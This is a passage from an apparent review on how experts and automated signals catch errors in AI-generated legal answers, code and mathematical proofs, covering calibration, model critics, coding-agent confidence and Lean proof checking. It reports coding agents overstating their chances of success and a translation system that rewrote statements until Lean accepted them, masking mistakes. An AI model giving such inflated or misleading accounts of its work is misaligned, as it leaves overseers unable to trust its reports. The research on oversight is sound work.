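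On average, the models wrongly rejected 2.2% of the supported statements, and wrongly accepted 4.3% of the contradicted ones and 15.4% of those with no basis in the decision. The models differed widely on this last group, of which Llama-3.3-70B accepted 49% and Gemini 3 Flash 4%. Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage, because it had extracted the examples on which the statements were modelled and seems to have written the statements too.

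The models did worst at rejecting statements that mentioned a second, relevant case the decision never cited. They also sometimes missed statements that attributed the majority's view to a dissenting judge. A lawyer who had read the decision might catch either error, but the test included no lawyers.

Some of the errors are debatable. One decision referred to a traffic offence only by its section number, while the statement called it "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". At least six of the seven models accepted the statement. Demir and Canbaz counted this as a mistake because the decision does not contain those words, but the description was legally accurate, so a lawyer who knew the section might have accepted it too.

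### Confidence signals on legal questions

The most detailed measurements of model confidence on legal questions cover models now several generations old. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 about randomly chosen federal cases. For each question, they compared the model's answer at temperature 0 with ten more answers at temperature 1, and used the share that matched as the confidence signal.

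Dahl and colleagues then measured the average gap between this agreement and the share of right answers. It was 0.06 for PaLM 2, 0.10 for GPT-3.5, 0.19 for GPT-4 and 0.42 for Llama 2, and all four models were overconfident. GPT-4 made the fewest errors, but its agreement predicted its accuracy less well than PaLM 2's or GPT-3.5's did.

The size of the problem depended on the question. The next table shows GPT-4's results on federal appeals court cases. GPT-4 was overconfident, so adding the gap to its share of right answers gives its approximate average agreement.

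| Question | Wrong answers | Gap | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 49% | 0.36 | about 87% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 49% | 0.17 | about 68% |
| What is the citation? | 73% | 0.14 | about 42% |
| Who wrote the majority opinion? | 95% | 0.35 | about 40% |

GPT-4 named the wrong court about half the time but usually repeated its answer. Even if it had repeated every right answer all ten times, its wrong answers would still have had an average agreement of about 74%. Dahl and colleagues found that the models named the best-known courts and judges too often, which would explain why GPT-4 kept giving the same wrong name.

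Wrong citations are easier to catch by checking whether repeated answers agree, because a model that doesn't know the volume and page can guess many different numbers. PaLM 2 gave a wrong citation for almost every appeals court case, and its further answers almost never matched the first. A rule that flagged low agreement would have caught nearly all of these errors. But the test had hardly any right answers, so it doesn't show how often the rule would flag correct citations.

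These results measure only calibration. Dahl and colleagues did not report an AUROC, so their figures can't be converted into a sensitivity for comparison with a lawyer's.

For questions without a simple reference answer, such as what a case decided, Dahl and colleagues asked each model twice and used GPT-4 to look for contradictions. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Dahl and colleagues warned that this method misses errors the model repeats. For instance, GPT-4 tended to state that a dispute had ended with the Supreme Court's decision, although many cases go back to a lower court. A later check by hand shows confident errors more directly.

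Liu and colleagues checked 300 of these statements, one for each case, against Westlaw. Of the 300, 115 had originally been labelled as not hallucinated because the model's two answers were consistent. Only 42 of the 300 statements were correct. Even if all 42 were among the 115, the other 73 (63%) would still be wrong.

Used as a checker, the contradiction test would have flagged the other 185 statements. Since 258 of the 300 were wrong, it would have caught at most 72% of the errors. The test is crude because it compares only two answers, and the sample was not random because Liu and colleagues chose consistent statements where they could. The 63% is therefore not an estimate for legal answers in general, but it shows that a model can repeat a wrong account of a case without contradicting itself.

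In more recent multiple-choice tests by Sychev and colleagues, token entropy was useless for finding wrong answers to law questions with one model and weak with the other. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from writing a brief, where a signal would have to pick out one bad citation among many good ones. The probes by Obeso and colleagues are closer to this task because they score each citation separately, but their good results on medical answers don't show how well they would work on briefs.

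### Legal training and the errors a reader notices

In *Caveat Lector*, Mik (2024) argues that less competent users will detect fewer hallucinations. A model's fluent legal prose looks plausible and discourages checking, and a reader without legal training has little to compare it with. Mik warns that even experienced lawyers may mistake good legal writing for knowledge of the law.

This argument is much stronger for some errors than for others. A person without legal training can find out whether a case exists if they know to check and have access to a database. One Canadian tribunal told a party without a lawyer that this took only a simple search of CanLII, the country's free collection of judgments. In the United States, free collections are less complete and commercial providers can charge up to $100 per search, so access may matter more than training. But someone who opens *Robers*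 still has to work out what the court decided, and training should help most with that.

Trained readers also miss simple errors. When Liu and colleagues examined GPT-5's apparent false alarms, they found more than ten real mistakes in the original briefs, all filed before ChatGPT existed. They had chosen these appeal briefs for their high standard of citation. One brief gave a volume number as 216 instead of 276, and another cited *Plyler v. Doe* as "Plyer". Lawyers can therefore overlook details that software finds easily, but we don't know how often, because nobody checked the briefs for every error.

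Lawyers may disagree about what counts as an error when a question requires judgment. Mik points out that many legal questions have more than one defensible answer, so whether an answer is wrong can depend on the reader's own view of the law. Magesh and colleagues measured this disagreement indirectly. After their legally trained team had graded the research tools' answers, another member regraded 48 of them using only the written instructions. The two sets of grades matched for 41 answers (85%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. If such grades were used as an answer key, a lawyer being tested could lose marks on some answers merely for disagreeing with the grader.

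None of these studies gave AI answers to lawyers, law students and laypeople and counted the errors each group found. The graders in the Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues came closest to doing a lawyer's review, but the study treated their verdicts as correct, so it can't show how many errors they missed. In medicine, Agarwal and colleagues found that people with health degrees were better than laypeople at spotting planted errors. It is reasonable to expect lawyers to have a similar advantage at spotting misdescribed cases and bad arguments, but its size is unknown. Lawyers relying on a draft to meet a deadline may also do worse than lawyers asked to find its mistakes, just as the physicians did worse when they used faulty advice to reach a diagnosis.

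## Programmers and generated code

Unlike a doctor or a lawyer, a programmer can check an AI answer by running it. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with the known correct result. If the test is sound, a failure proves that the code is wrong, so good tests raise few false alarms. Their sensitivity depends on which inputs someone thought to try. Programmers can also read the code, so a confidence signal is useful only if it finds errors that reading and testing miss, or finds the same errors with less effort.

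None of the studies below compared how many errors programmers and a confidence signal found in the same code. The results for programmers date from 2023 and 2024 and concern short pieces of code, while those for signals extend into 2026 and cover some changes that span several files.

### How many errors programmers catch

Programmers miss many wrong answers even when they can run the code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) tested the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, on 517 questions from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. About 52% of the answers contained an error. Twelve programmers compared 56 pairs of answers, each made up of one of these answers and one written by a person on the site. They failed to recognise 39% of the wrong ChatGPT answers as wrong.

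The 61% is a sensitivity (the share of wrong answers the programmers caught), so it doesn't measure how often they rejected correct answers. It may also be higher than it would be in ordinary work, because each ChatGPT answer came with a human answer to the same question. Four participants said they had compared the two to see which made more sense.

In Kabir and colleagues' study, all 12 participants ran code from at least one answer on their own computers. They tended to miss errors when an answer was hard to check, for example because it required a full development environment or long reading of the documentation. Seven participants said that the thorough, readable explanations had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between knowing the topic and overlooking an error. With 56 pairs, they could have detected only a strong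 link.

More experience and more time did not close the gap in the study by McAleese and colleagues, whose paid reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python. CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI built from GPT-4 and trained to write code reviews, caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did, and so did an ordinary ChatGPT model.

The comparison between CriticGPT and human reviewers was biased in both directions. The contractors who planted the bugs had to check that a model critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder for models. But CriticGPT had trained mostly on bugs planted in the same way, which gave it an advantage. On natural bugs, contractors who didn't know who had written each review preferred the model's reviews to the human ones 63% of the time, though this figure measures preference rather than the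 number of bugs found.

McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. Some also didn't know the software library, and some of the bugs were hard to see. CriticGPT wrote longer reviews, but it reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than reviewers working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did by itself. They often deleted its comments but seldom added their own.

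### Why a doubtful token is often harmless

Token probability measures how predictable a token was, and in many places in code, several tokens would be equally right. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of naming a variable. The model has many suitable names available, so each gets a low probability.

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that reverses a piece of text, and the model writes this:

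```python
def reverse_text(text):
    return text[::1]
```

In Python, `[::-1]` steps backwards through the text. The function uses `[::1]`, without the minus sign, so it steps forwards and returns the text unchanged. The table gives invented but plausible probabilities and treats the name as a single token.

| Token | Probability | What else the model could have written | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
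| `reverse_text` | 0.20 | `reverse`, `flip_text`, `reverse_string` | Yes |
| `1` | 0.90 | `-1` | No |

Software that flags every token with a probability below 0.5 would flag the harmless name but miss the incorrect `1`. A threshold high enough to catch the `1` would still flag the name, along with every other token of middling probability. A single test reveals the bug, because `reverse_text("abc")` returns "abc" instead of "cba".

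Vasconcelos and colleagues tested such highlights on 30 programmers, in an experiment covered in a later section, and give a similar example from a real model. The low-probability token was the function's name, but the error was a `1` that should have been `-1`.

A name can also be wrong. In another of their tasks, the model named a function `is_ugly` when the task required `isUgly`, so other code calling `isUgly` would fail. The probability alone can't distinguish a name that can be chosen freely from one that has to match something elsewhere in the program.

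Comparing repeated answers as text can also make correct code look uncertain, because five correct solutions may use five different variable names. Software can instead run all five on the same inputs and group those with the same outputs, much as semantic entropy groups sentences by meaning. If all five leave out the same minus sign, their outputs will still match and the check will miss the error.

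### Signals for single lines and functions

High token probability does not guarantee that code works. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) had older models, including GPT-3.5, fill in missing lines in popular Python projects, then ran the projects' tests. Only 52% of the lines with an average token probability above 90% passed.

Rescaling the probabilities to match past results corrects the overconfidence but does little to separate good lines from bad. Spiess and colleagues measured the squared difference between each rescaled probability and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. With GPT-3.5, this error was only 8% lower than if every line had been given the overall pass rate as its probability. GPT-3.5's stated confidence brought no improvement. Showing the model similar examples before asking it to judge each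 line brought the improvement to 15%.

The rescaling also has to suit the task. When the researchers fitted it to single lines and applied it to whole functions, the error was more than twice that of the constant guess. A team that moves a signal to a different kind of programming task therefore has to collect new results and refit the rescaling, which Spiess and colleagues found could take more than 64 examples.

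It helps a programmer reviewing a long function to know which lines to check. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, tested several ways of finding those lines. GPT-4o and a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote solutions to programming problems. When a solution failed its tests, stronger models looked for the smallest change that made it pass, and the researchers counted the changed lines as wrong. If the models found no such change, the researchers compared the solution with a reference answer where one existed.

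The next table gives AUROCs for telling wrong lines from right ones. The last two columns cover only RepoCod, a set of tasks from popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. For these columns, the researchers trained the probes on the other problem sets.

| Method | GPT-4o, all sets | Qwen, all sets | GPT-4o, RepoCod | Qwen, RepoCod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
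| Agreement with five more solutions | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Stated confidence for each line | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Probe on a 0.5-billion-parameter model | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Probe on a 7-billion-parameter model | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The probes did best on the mixed sets and lost most of their advantage on real projects they hadn't been trained on. Some of their success on the mixed sets may come from detecting which original set a problem came from. GPT-4o failed about 76% of the RepoCod tasks but only 15% of the problems in an easier set, so a probe that only detected RepoCod code would score above chance.

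Agreement between repeated solutions performed best on the GitHub tasks, and it needs no access to the model's internals. An AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a sensitivity of about 37% at a false-alarm rate of 10%, under the bell-curve assumption from the section on fair tests. A programmer who read only the flagged lines would therefore miss most of the wrong lines.

In the strict sense, only the 7-billion-parameter probe on Qwen's own code is a confidence signal, since the others read a different model.

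### Signals for whole programming tasks

CriticGPT reviewed short snippets and couldn't open other files. Programmers now also give whole tasks to coding agents, models that work in many steps, searching through a project, editing its files and running commands. The agent produces a patch, a set of changes to the project, and the confidence signal has to predict whether the whole patch works.

A model's stated confidence is much less useful for checking generated code than for checking answers to ordinary questions. In a 2026 test of Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the models' stated confidence was informative on structured question-answering tasks but much less so on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems reported in GitHub projects. The test covered only 2,004 decisions across four benchmarks, so the difference between the two kinds of task is more reliable than any exact figure.

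*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in stronger models. The researchers gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes 107 lines across four files on average. Each model estimated the chance of success before work on a task began, after reading its finished patch, and after being told to search the patch for bugs. These estimates count as stated confidence because the same model wrote the patches. While estimating, the model could read the project's files but couldn't run code.

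| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after reading the patch | AUROC before starting | AUROC after reading the patch | AUROC after searching for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models predicted success rates at least twice as high as their actual rates. Reading the finished patch seemed to make their estimates less informative, perhaps because a plausible patch raises confidence. But with 100 tasks, the differences between the three approaches could be due to chance. The best AUROC was 0.64, which converts to a sensitivity of only about 22% at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

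A search for bugs can turn up a real flaw. One patch that failed was supposed to make a new identifier appear in a library catalogue's output. It added the identifier to the list of fields to fetch, and the ordinary review gave it an 85% chance of being right. The review that looked for bugs gave it a 25% chance, having found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out.

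Over all the tasks, however, the bug search lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence in good and bad patches alike. This brought its estimates closer to its true success rate but did not make them better at separating good patches from bad ones. For the other two models, confidence fell more on failed patches than on successful ones, but Kaddour and colleagues could not rule out chance. The bug search also raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52.

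Automated signals are better at predicting whether code will run without crashing than whether it is correct. Grotov and Malykh (2026), in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, predicted whether an agent's next piece of code would crash. On SWE-bench Verified, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.57 and average token probability had 0.65 to 0.68. A classifier trained on the whole record of token probabilities reached 0.82.

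For agents that don't supply token probabilities, Grotov and Malykh used a small open model to compute how surprising each token in the agent's text was. After training on the agent's past work, this method reached 0.77. It worked better when it scored reasoning and code separately, because the reasoning is always less predictable than the code and hides the code's small surprises.

The researchers then used the score to block risky code and make the agent plan again. The software blocked 72% of the code that would have crashed and 14% of the code that would have run. If 21% of the code crashes, as it did without the software, about 58% of the blocked code would have crashed. The crash rate fell to 15% and the agent used 14% fewer tokens, but it solved 44% of tasks instead of 49%. Running the code would have revealed all of these crashes, so the score saved tokens but didn't find errors that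 would otherwise have been missed.

### What a passed test leaves open

The function that fails to reverse its text would pass a test that checks whether `reverse_text("level")` returns "level", because the word reads the same in both directions. That test runs every line of the function. Programmers often measure what share of the code their tests run, but tests that run all of it can still miss an error.

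Errors at a boundary are especially easy to miss. In an example from Gros and Devanbu, GPT-4o had to write a function that shifts the digits of a number to the right by a given number of places, or reverses them if the shift is greater than the number of digits. GPT-4o wrote "greater than or equal to", so the code fails only when the shift equals the number of digits. A tester who tries only smaller and larger shifts would find nothing wrong.

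Tests can also reject correct code. Spiess and colleagues found that about 7% of the generated lines that exactly matched the original code still failed a test, because of "flaky" tests, whose results depend on the network, the order in which they run or other conditions. A programmer can rerun a failed test, but a benchmark usually records the failure as an error by the model. Accepting only exact matches would be far too strict, because about half of the lines that passed the tests differed from the original.

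Faulty tests make a good signal look worse than it is. Suppose that 20% of the patches that the tests reject are in fact right, that 5% of the patches they accept are wrong, and that these mistakes are unrelated to the signal's scores. Then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 0.20 − 0.05) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

A signal with a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear to have an AUROC of 0.725. For it to appear as low as GPT-5.2-Codex's 0.58, the two shares would have to add up to about 73%. Bad tests may therefore explain part of the poor results on whole tasks, but probably not most of them.

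### Syntax, logic, security and misread requirements

A syntax error breaks the rules of the programming language. The computer reports it as soon as someone tries to run the code, so experts and confidence signals add little. Such errors were already rare with GPT-3.5. Kabir and colleagues found that 98% of its code examples were syntactically correct.

Logic errors were far more common. In the same analysis, 48% of the code examples had faulty logic and 39% misused an API, the set of commands through which a program uses other software. One example kept reducing a number inside a loop until the program divided by zero. Tests are the best way to find these errors, if someone chooses inputs that trigger them. If no tests exist, a programmer can have the model solve the same problem several times and use the agreement between its solutions to help decide which lines to read first.

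**Security.** Insecure code often does what an ordinary user wants. McAleese and colleagues give the example of a function that was supposed to open only files inside a folder called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with the folder's name, so it would also accept a file in a neighbouring folder called `/safedir_old`. The code would pass a test with one permitted file and one obviously forbidden file. To find the error, someone testing or reading the code would have to think like an attacker.

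CriticGPT detected this flaw, but none of these studies measured how well confidence signals find security errors in general. A model may well give an insecure pattern a high probability if the pattern is common in its training text. A team also can't assume that its programmers will be suspicious. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code than those without one, and were more confident in their code.

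A model can misread the requirements and write code that runs but solves the wrong problem. Kabir and colleagues attribute 54% of the errors they found to ChatGPT's failure to understand a concept in the question. One programmer asked why a web page didn't show its file-upload control, and ChatGPT explained how to set file paths and find files on a computer. If the same model also writes the tests, it may repeat its misunderstanding in them, so that the wrong code passes.

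When a request is ambiguous, a model's repeated solutions may differ, and a confidence signal can detect the differences. If the model misreads the request in the same way each time, the solutions will agree. The person who asked for the software is then best placed to notice the mistake, and can do so by trying the software, even without being able to read the code.

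## Scientists and mathematicians

Scientists use models to recall facts, predict experimental results and write long arguments such as proofs. One large test compared neuroscientists' answers with answers chosen using a score based on token probabilities, on the same items, but it did not test how well either method checked a model's answers. In the mathematical studies, experts and model judges both graded model-written proofs, but none of these studies reports comparing experts with a confidence signal on the same proofs.

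### Predicting the result of an experiment

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test in which the task is to pick the original abstract from a pair. The originals come from the 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience*. For 200 of them, neuroscientists wrote a second version that changed the result but kept the background and methods, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases". GPT-4 produced another 100 pairs.

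The 171 participants were mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, with an average of ten years' experience in neuroscience. Each judged up to nine pairs from memory and rated their confidence. Software computed each model's perplexity on both versions and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. The size of the difference served as the model's confidence.

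The 15 models chose correctly 81.4% of the time on average, and the neuroscientists 63.4%. Guessing would give 50%. Human accuracy rose to 66.2% when counting only the 20% of answers to each item with the highest self-rated expertise. The models did much worse when they received only the sentences with the changed results, so their advantage came partly from the background and methods. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts.

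People and models were both right more often when they were more confident. Luo and colleagues call this calibration, though they tested only whether accuracy rose with confidence, not whether the two matched.

Picking one of two versions is much easier for a perplexity score than finding an error in a single text. Suppose that an abstract on a common topic has a perplexity of 8.0 and its altered version 8.2, while an abstract on an unusual topic has 12.0 and its altered version 12.3. Choosing the lower number gives the right answer both times. But someone with only one abstract needs a threshold, and any threshold that flags the false abstract at 8.2 also flags the true one at 12.0. The AUROC for these four texts is 0.75. With 200 pairs spaced in the same way, it would be

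(200 + 1) / (2 × 200) = 0.50,

although the score for choosing within pairs would still be 100%. The models' 81.4% is therefore not equivalent to an AUROC of 0.81 for checking single answers.

Unlike in ordinary checking, BrainBench participants knew that exactly one version was wrong, and the errors were planted rather than made by the tested models. The published version also counts as correct even if its finding later fails to replicate.

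Low perplexity is no reason for a scientist to believe a result. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench, which suggests that models can succeed at the task using statistical patterns that need not resemble a scientist's reasoning.

### Combining experts and models by confidence

Neuroscientists and models mostly found different pairs hard. The correlation in difficulty was 0.15 between neuroscientists and models, compared with 0.75 between models. Combining their judgments could therefore correct some of each side's mistakes.

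Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested this on the 100 pairs from GPT-4. They had 503 human judgments and the choices of three Llama 2 models. For one person and one model, the probability that the first abstract is the original is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*β*₀ + *β*ₕ*x*ₕ + *β*ₘ*x*ₘ))).

Here *x*ₕ is the person's confidence, positive if they chose the first abstract and negative if they chose the second. The model's *x*ₘ is defined the same way. The researchers fitted the weights *β* on the other pairs. For example, if *β*₀ is 0, a person's choice of the first abstract might contribute +1.0 and a model's less confident choice of the second might contribute −0.4. The sum is 0.6, so *p* is about 0.65 and the team chooses the first abstract.

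Adding a person improved every team of one, two or three models, although the models were more accurate than people on average. The neuroscientists were right 63% of the time when their confidence was low, 67% when moderate and 82% when high. When the researchers gave every judgment the same confidence, adding a person no longer reliably improved the teams.

The gain in this study came from a formula that combined separate answers. Nobody saw anyone else's judgment or a model's score, so the result doesn't show that an expert would use the model's confidence well. Yáñez and colleagues deliberately chose models that were not far ahead of people, and they expect the benefit to shrink as models improve.

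### Missing knowledge and faulty reasoning

Luo and colleagues suggest that their method may work less well in mathematics, which relies on logical deduction. Tests of token entropy by Sychev and colleagues give this some support. With the model Phi-4, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.73 in biology but only 0.55 in mathematics. The mathematics figure converts to a sensitivity of about 13% at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

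| Multiple-choice questions | AUROC, Phi-4 | AUROC, Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Physics | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Chemistry | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| All subjects, few reasoning steps | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| All subjects, many reasoning steps | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Sychev and colleagues conclude that entropy mainly reveals missing knowledge. A model that lacks a fact may divide its probability among several options, which raises the entropy, but one that reasons incorrectly can still give nearly all the probability to a single option.

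The evidence for this account is modest. The gap between questions with few and many reasoning steps was only 0.06 for both models, and another language model estimated the number of steps. With Qwen 72B, entropy did better in mathematics than in history (0.67) or law (0.69), although one would expect recall to matter more in those two subjects. The near-chance results on similar scientists also showed that recall does not guarantee a good signal.

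No expert checked these answers. For recalled facts, a confidence signal can direct a scientist to gaps in the model's knowledge, but the scientist can also look the facts up. Scientists can't look up the result of an unpublished experiment, and the models had their clearest advantage over people on experiments of this kind.

### Mathematicians and model judges on written proofs

Checkers that can follow the steps gain an advantage when an argument is long. One false step can invalidate a proof with a hundred sound ones, yet it barely changes the average confidence over all the tokens. Comparing repeated attempts at a proof is also difficult, because two correct proofs may take entirely different routes.

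Checking only the final answers would miss many bad proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 model-written proofs for competition problems, most at high-school level. On problems with a definite final answer, OpenAI's o3 was right about as often as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But when the researchers also required a valid proof, Gemini's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 114 of more than 1,700 wrong solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote 109 of those.

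Thirteen judges, all former participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their country's selection for it, graded the proofs as correct or incorrect. Two judges graded about a tenth of them and agreed 90.4% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and each judge is wrong on a share *p* of proofs, then

0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²,

which gives *p* = 5%. The real figure may be higher. Most disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked an error, and two judges can overlook the same one.

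GPT-5 judged 292 proofs and agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of them, or 90.8% when it judged each proof five times and the majority decided. Two people agreed with each other about as often, though on a different set of proofs. After the first several hundred proofs, the human judges also saw summaries from another model, o4-mini, that pointed out possible problems.

Three of the four models tested were worse at judging their own proofs than those of other models. For example, o3 judged 77% of its own proofs correctly and 85% to 88% of those by three other models. A team that uses a model to judge a proof would do better to choose a different model from the one that wrote it.

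Model judges looked less reliable on university mathematics. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 experts with at least some doctoral coursework in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The experts graded more than 1,300 proofs in their own fields and passed 67.7% of them. Seven model judges graded the same proofs. The table treats a failing grade as a flag. The false-alarm rates for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama follow from the published pass rates.

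| Model judge | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 62% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25% | about 2% |

Even GPT-5.2 Pro, the best judge overall, passed 38% of the proofs that the experts failed. Its verdicts matched the experts' about 82% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-5 on competition problems. The two tests used different judges, problems and pass marks, so the difference does not measure the effect of harder mathematics alone. Because the experts' grades served as the answer key, nobody measured how many errors the experts missed.

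The judges erred in different directions in different fields. In combinatorics, which often requires constructing a new object, they tended to give higher grades than the experts, by up to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this inflation arose because models wrote many bad proofs in combinatorics, which gave lenient judges more grades to inflate. In complex analysis, several judges were harsher than the experts, apparently because they penalised missing steps that a specialist would take for granted.

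Good average results can hide such mistakes because errors on individual proofs partly cancel out. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's average marks for 14 models correlated closely with human marks, at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. The researchers still recommend that humans verify individual grades.

A model judge can also correctly flag an answer as wrong but misidentify the error. In *GTBench* (2026), which covers graph theory, an expert and a model judge agreed about as well as two experts did. But on one topic, the experts classed the main errors as hallucinations, while the judge classed them as the use of a wrong algorithm. A mathematician who followed the judge's explanation might look for the error in the wrong place.

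### Research mathematics

Experts find research proofs hard to grade. For the second round of First Proof, mathematicians supplied ten problems from their own work whose proofs they had never published. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 30 expert referees reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems, with two or three referees for each submission. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) later used these reviews to test proof-checking software. It excluded one system and kept only the proofs on which the referees agreed, 16 out of roughly 30. Referees also considered novelty and exposition, so not every disagreement was about correctness.

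Software can find errors that expert readers miss. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, a checker built on leading language models, found a significant mistake in each of eleven preprints from OpenAI. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, and the preprints' main conclusions still held after revision. These case studies show that such software can help, but without a false-alarm rate they don't show how much work it would create for a mathematician.

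### What a formal proof checker guarantees

A formal proof checker, unlike a model judge or a confidence signal, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. The best-known one is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small core program in Lean, called the kernel, does the checking.

A confidence score can only make an error less likely, but if Lean's kernel accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms unless the kernel has a bug. The model's confidence doesn't affect the check, so an invalid step fails even if the model repeats it every time. The guarantee is also stronger than that of a passed software test, which covers only the inputs someone chose. A user still has to check that the proof adds no unproved assumptions and doesn't contain `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for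 a missing proof.

A rejected formal proof is much weaker evidence than an accepted one, because the formal version may fail through a translation mistake or a skipped detail even though the original argument is sound. In a 2025 comparison by Dekoninck and colleagues, models were also much worse at writing formal proofs than ordinary ones. The best specialised model proved fewer than 19% of a set of undergraduate competition problems in Lean, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct ordinary proofs for almost 83% of a subset of them. Formal systems have since been used on research problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes one that formalised seven theorems from two papers without using `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof.

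### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

The kernel cannot check whether the theorem in Lean is the one the mathematician had in mind. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One Lean version omits the condition that the set is nonempty, which makes the statement false. Another is trivially true and unrelated to the theorem.

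Changing the order of a few words can change what a mathematical statement means. "There is a point *y* such that, for every point *x*, *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*y*)" means that *f* has a maximum. "For every point *x* there is a point *y* such that *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*y*)" is always true, because *y* can be *x* itself. The proof checker Lean would accept a one-line proof of the second sentence. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of the statements that a leading translation system produced differed in meaning from the originals.

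Translation can even remove the error that needs to be found. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that converts students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged that the system misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, a student had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, and Lean could not process the statement as written. The system kept revising the statement until Lean accepted it, which corrected the student's mistake. The same could happen with a model's proof, and Lean would then approve an argument that the model never gave.

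Automatic tools can find some faulty statements, for example by searching for counterexamples, but *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that detecting many defects requires understanding what the statement means. In *M2F* (2026), a human expert therefore compares each formal theorem with its source. The researchers let model reviewers help sort the statements but not approve them, because the reviewers may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the statements. For a long proof, reading the theorem and its definitions still takes the expert much less time than checking every step.

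Sometimes the original wording is itself ambiguous. An AI system called Aristotle produced a Lean proof for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the version on the problem website was vague and that Erdős's intended meaning was unclear. Lean could check a proof of any precise version, but mathematicians had to decide which version answered his question.

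## What experts do when shown a flag

A flag is useful only if it improves what the expert does. Most of the evidence so far comes from studies that measured experts and software separately, so it can't show whether a doctor or programmer who sees a warning will act on it.

A few experiments have shown people warnings or machine estimates while they worked on a task, but the experiments used different kinds of software. Programmers saw highlights based on token probabilities, which are a confidence signal. Physicians saw ratings from model judges, and radiologists saw probabilities from an image classifier. A result for one of these may not apply to the others.

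### Four possible outcomes

An expert who sees flags may catch more errors, ignore the flags, reject correct answers because they are flagged, or check unflagged answers less carefully. Several of these can happen at once, and their effects can partly cancel out.

To tell them apart, researchers need two groups of experts to check the same answers, one with flags and one without. They can then compare how often each group rejects four kinds of answer.

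| Kind of answer | What a difference between the groups means |
|---|---|
| Wrong, flagged | More rejections with flags: experts catch more errors. No difference: they ignore the flags. |
| Correct, flagged | More rejections with flags: the flags cause false alarms. |
| Wrong, not flagged | Fewer rejections with flags: experts relax where no flag appears. |
| Correct, not flagged | Fewer rejections with flags: experts raise fewer false alarms of their own. |

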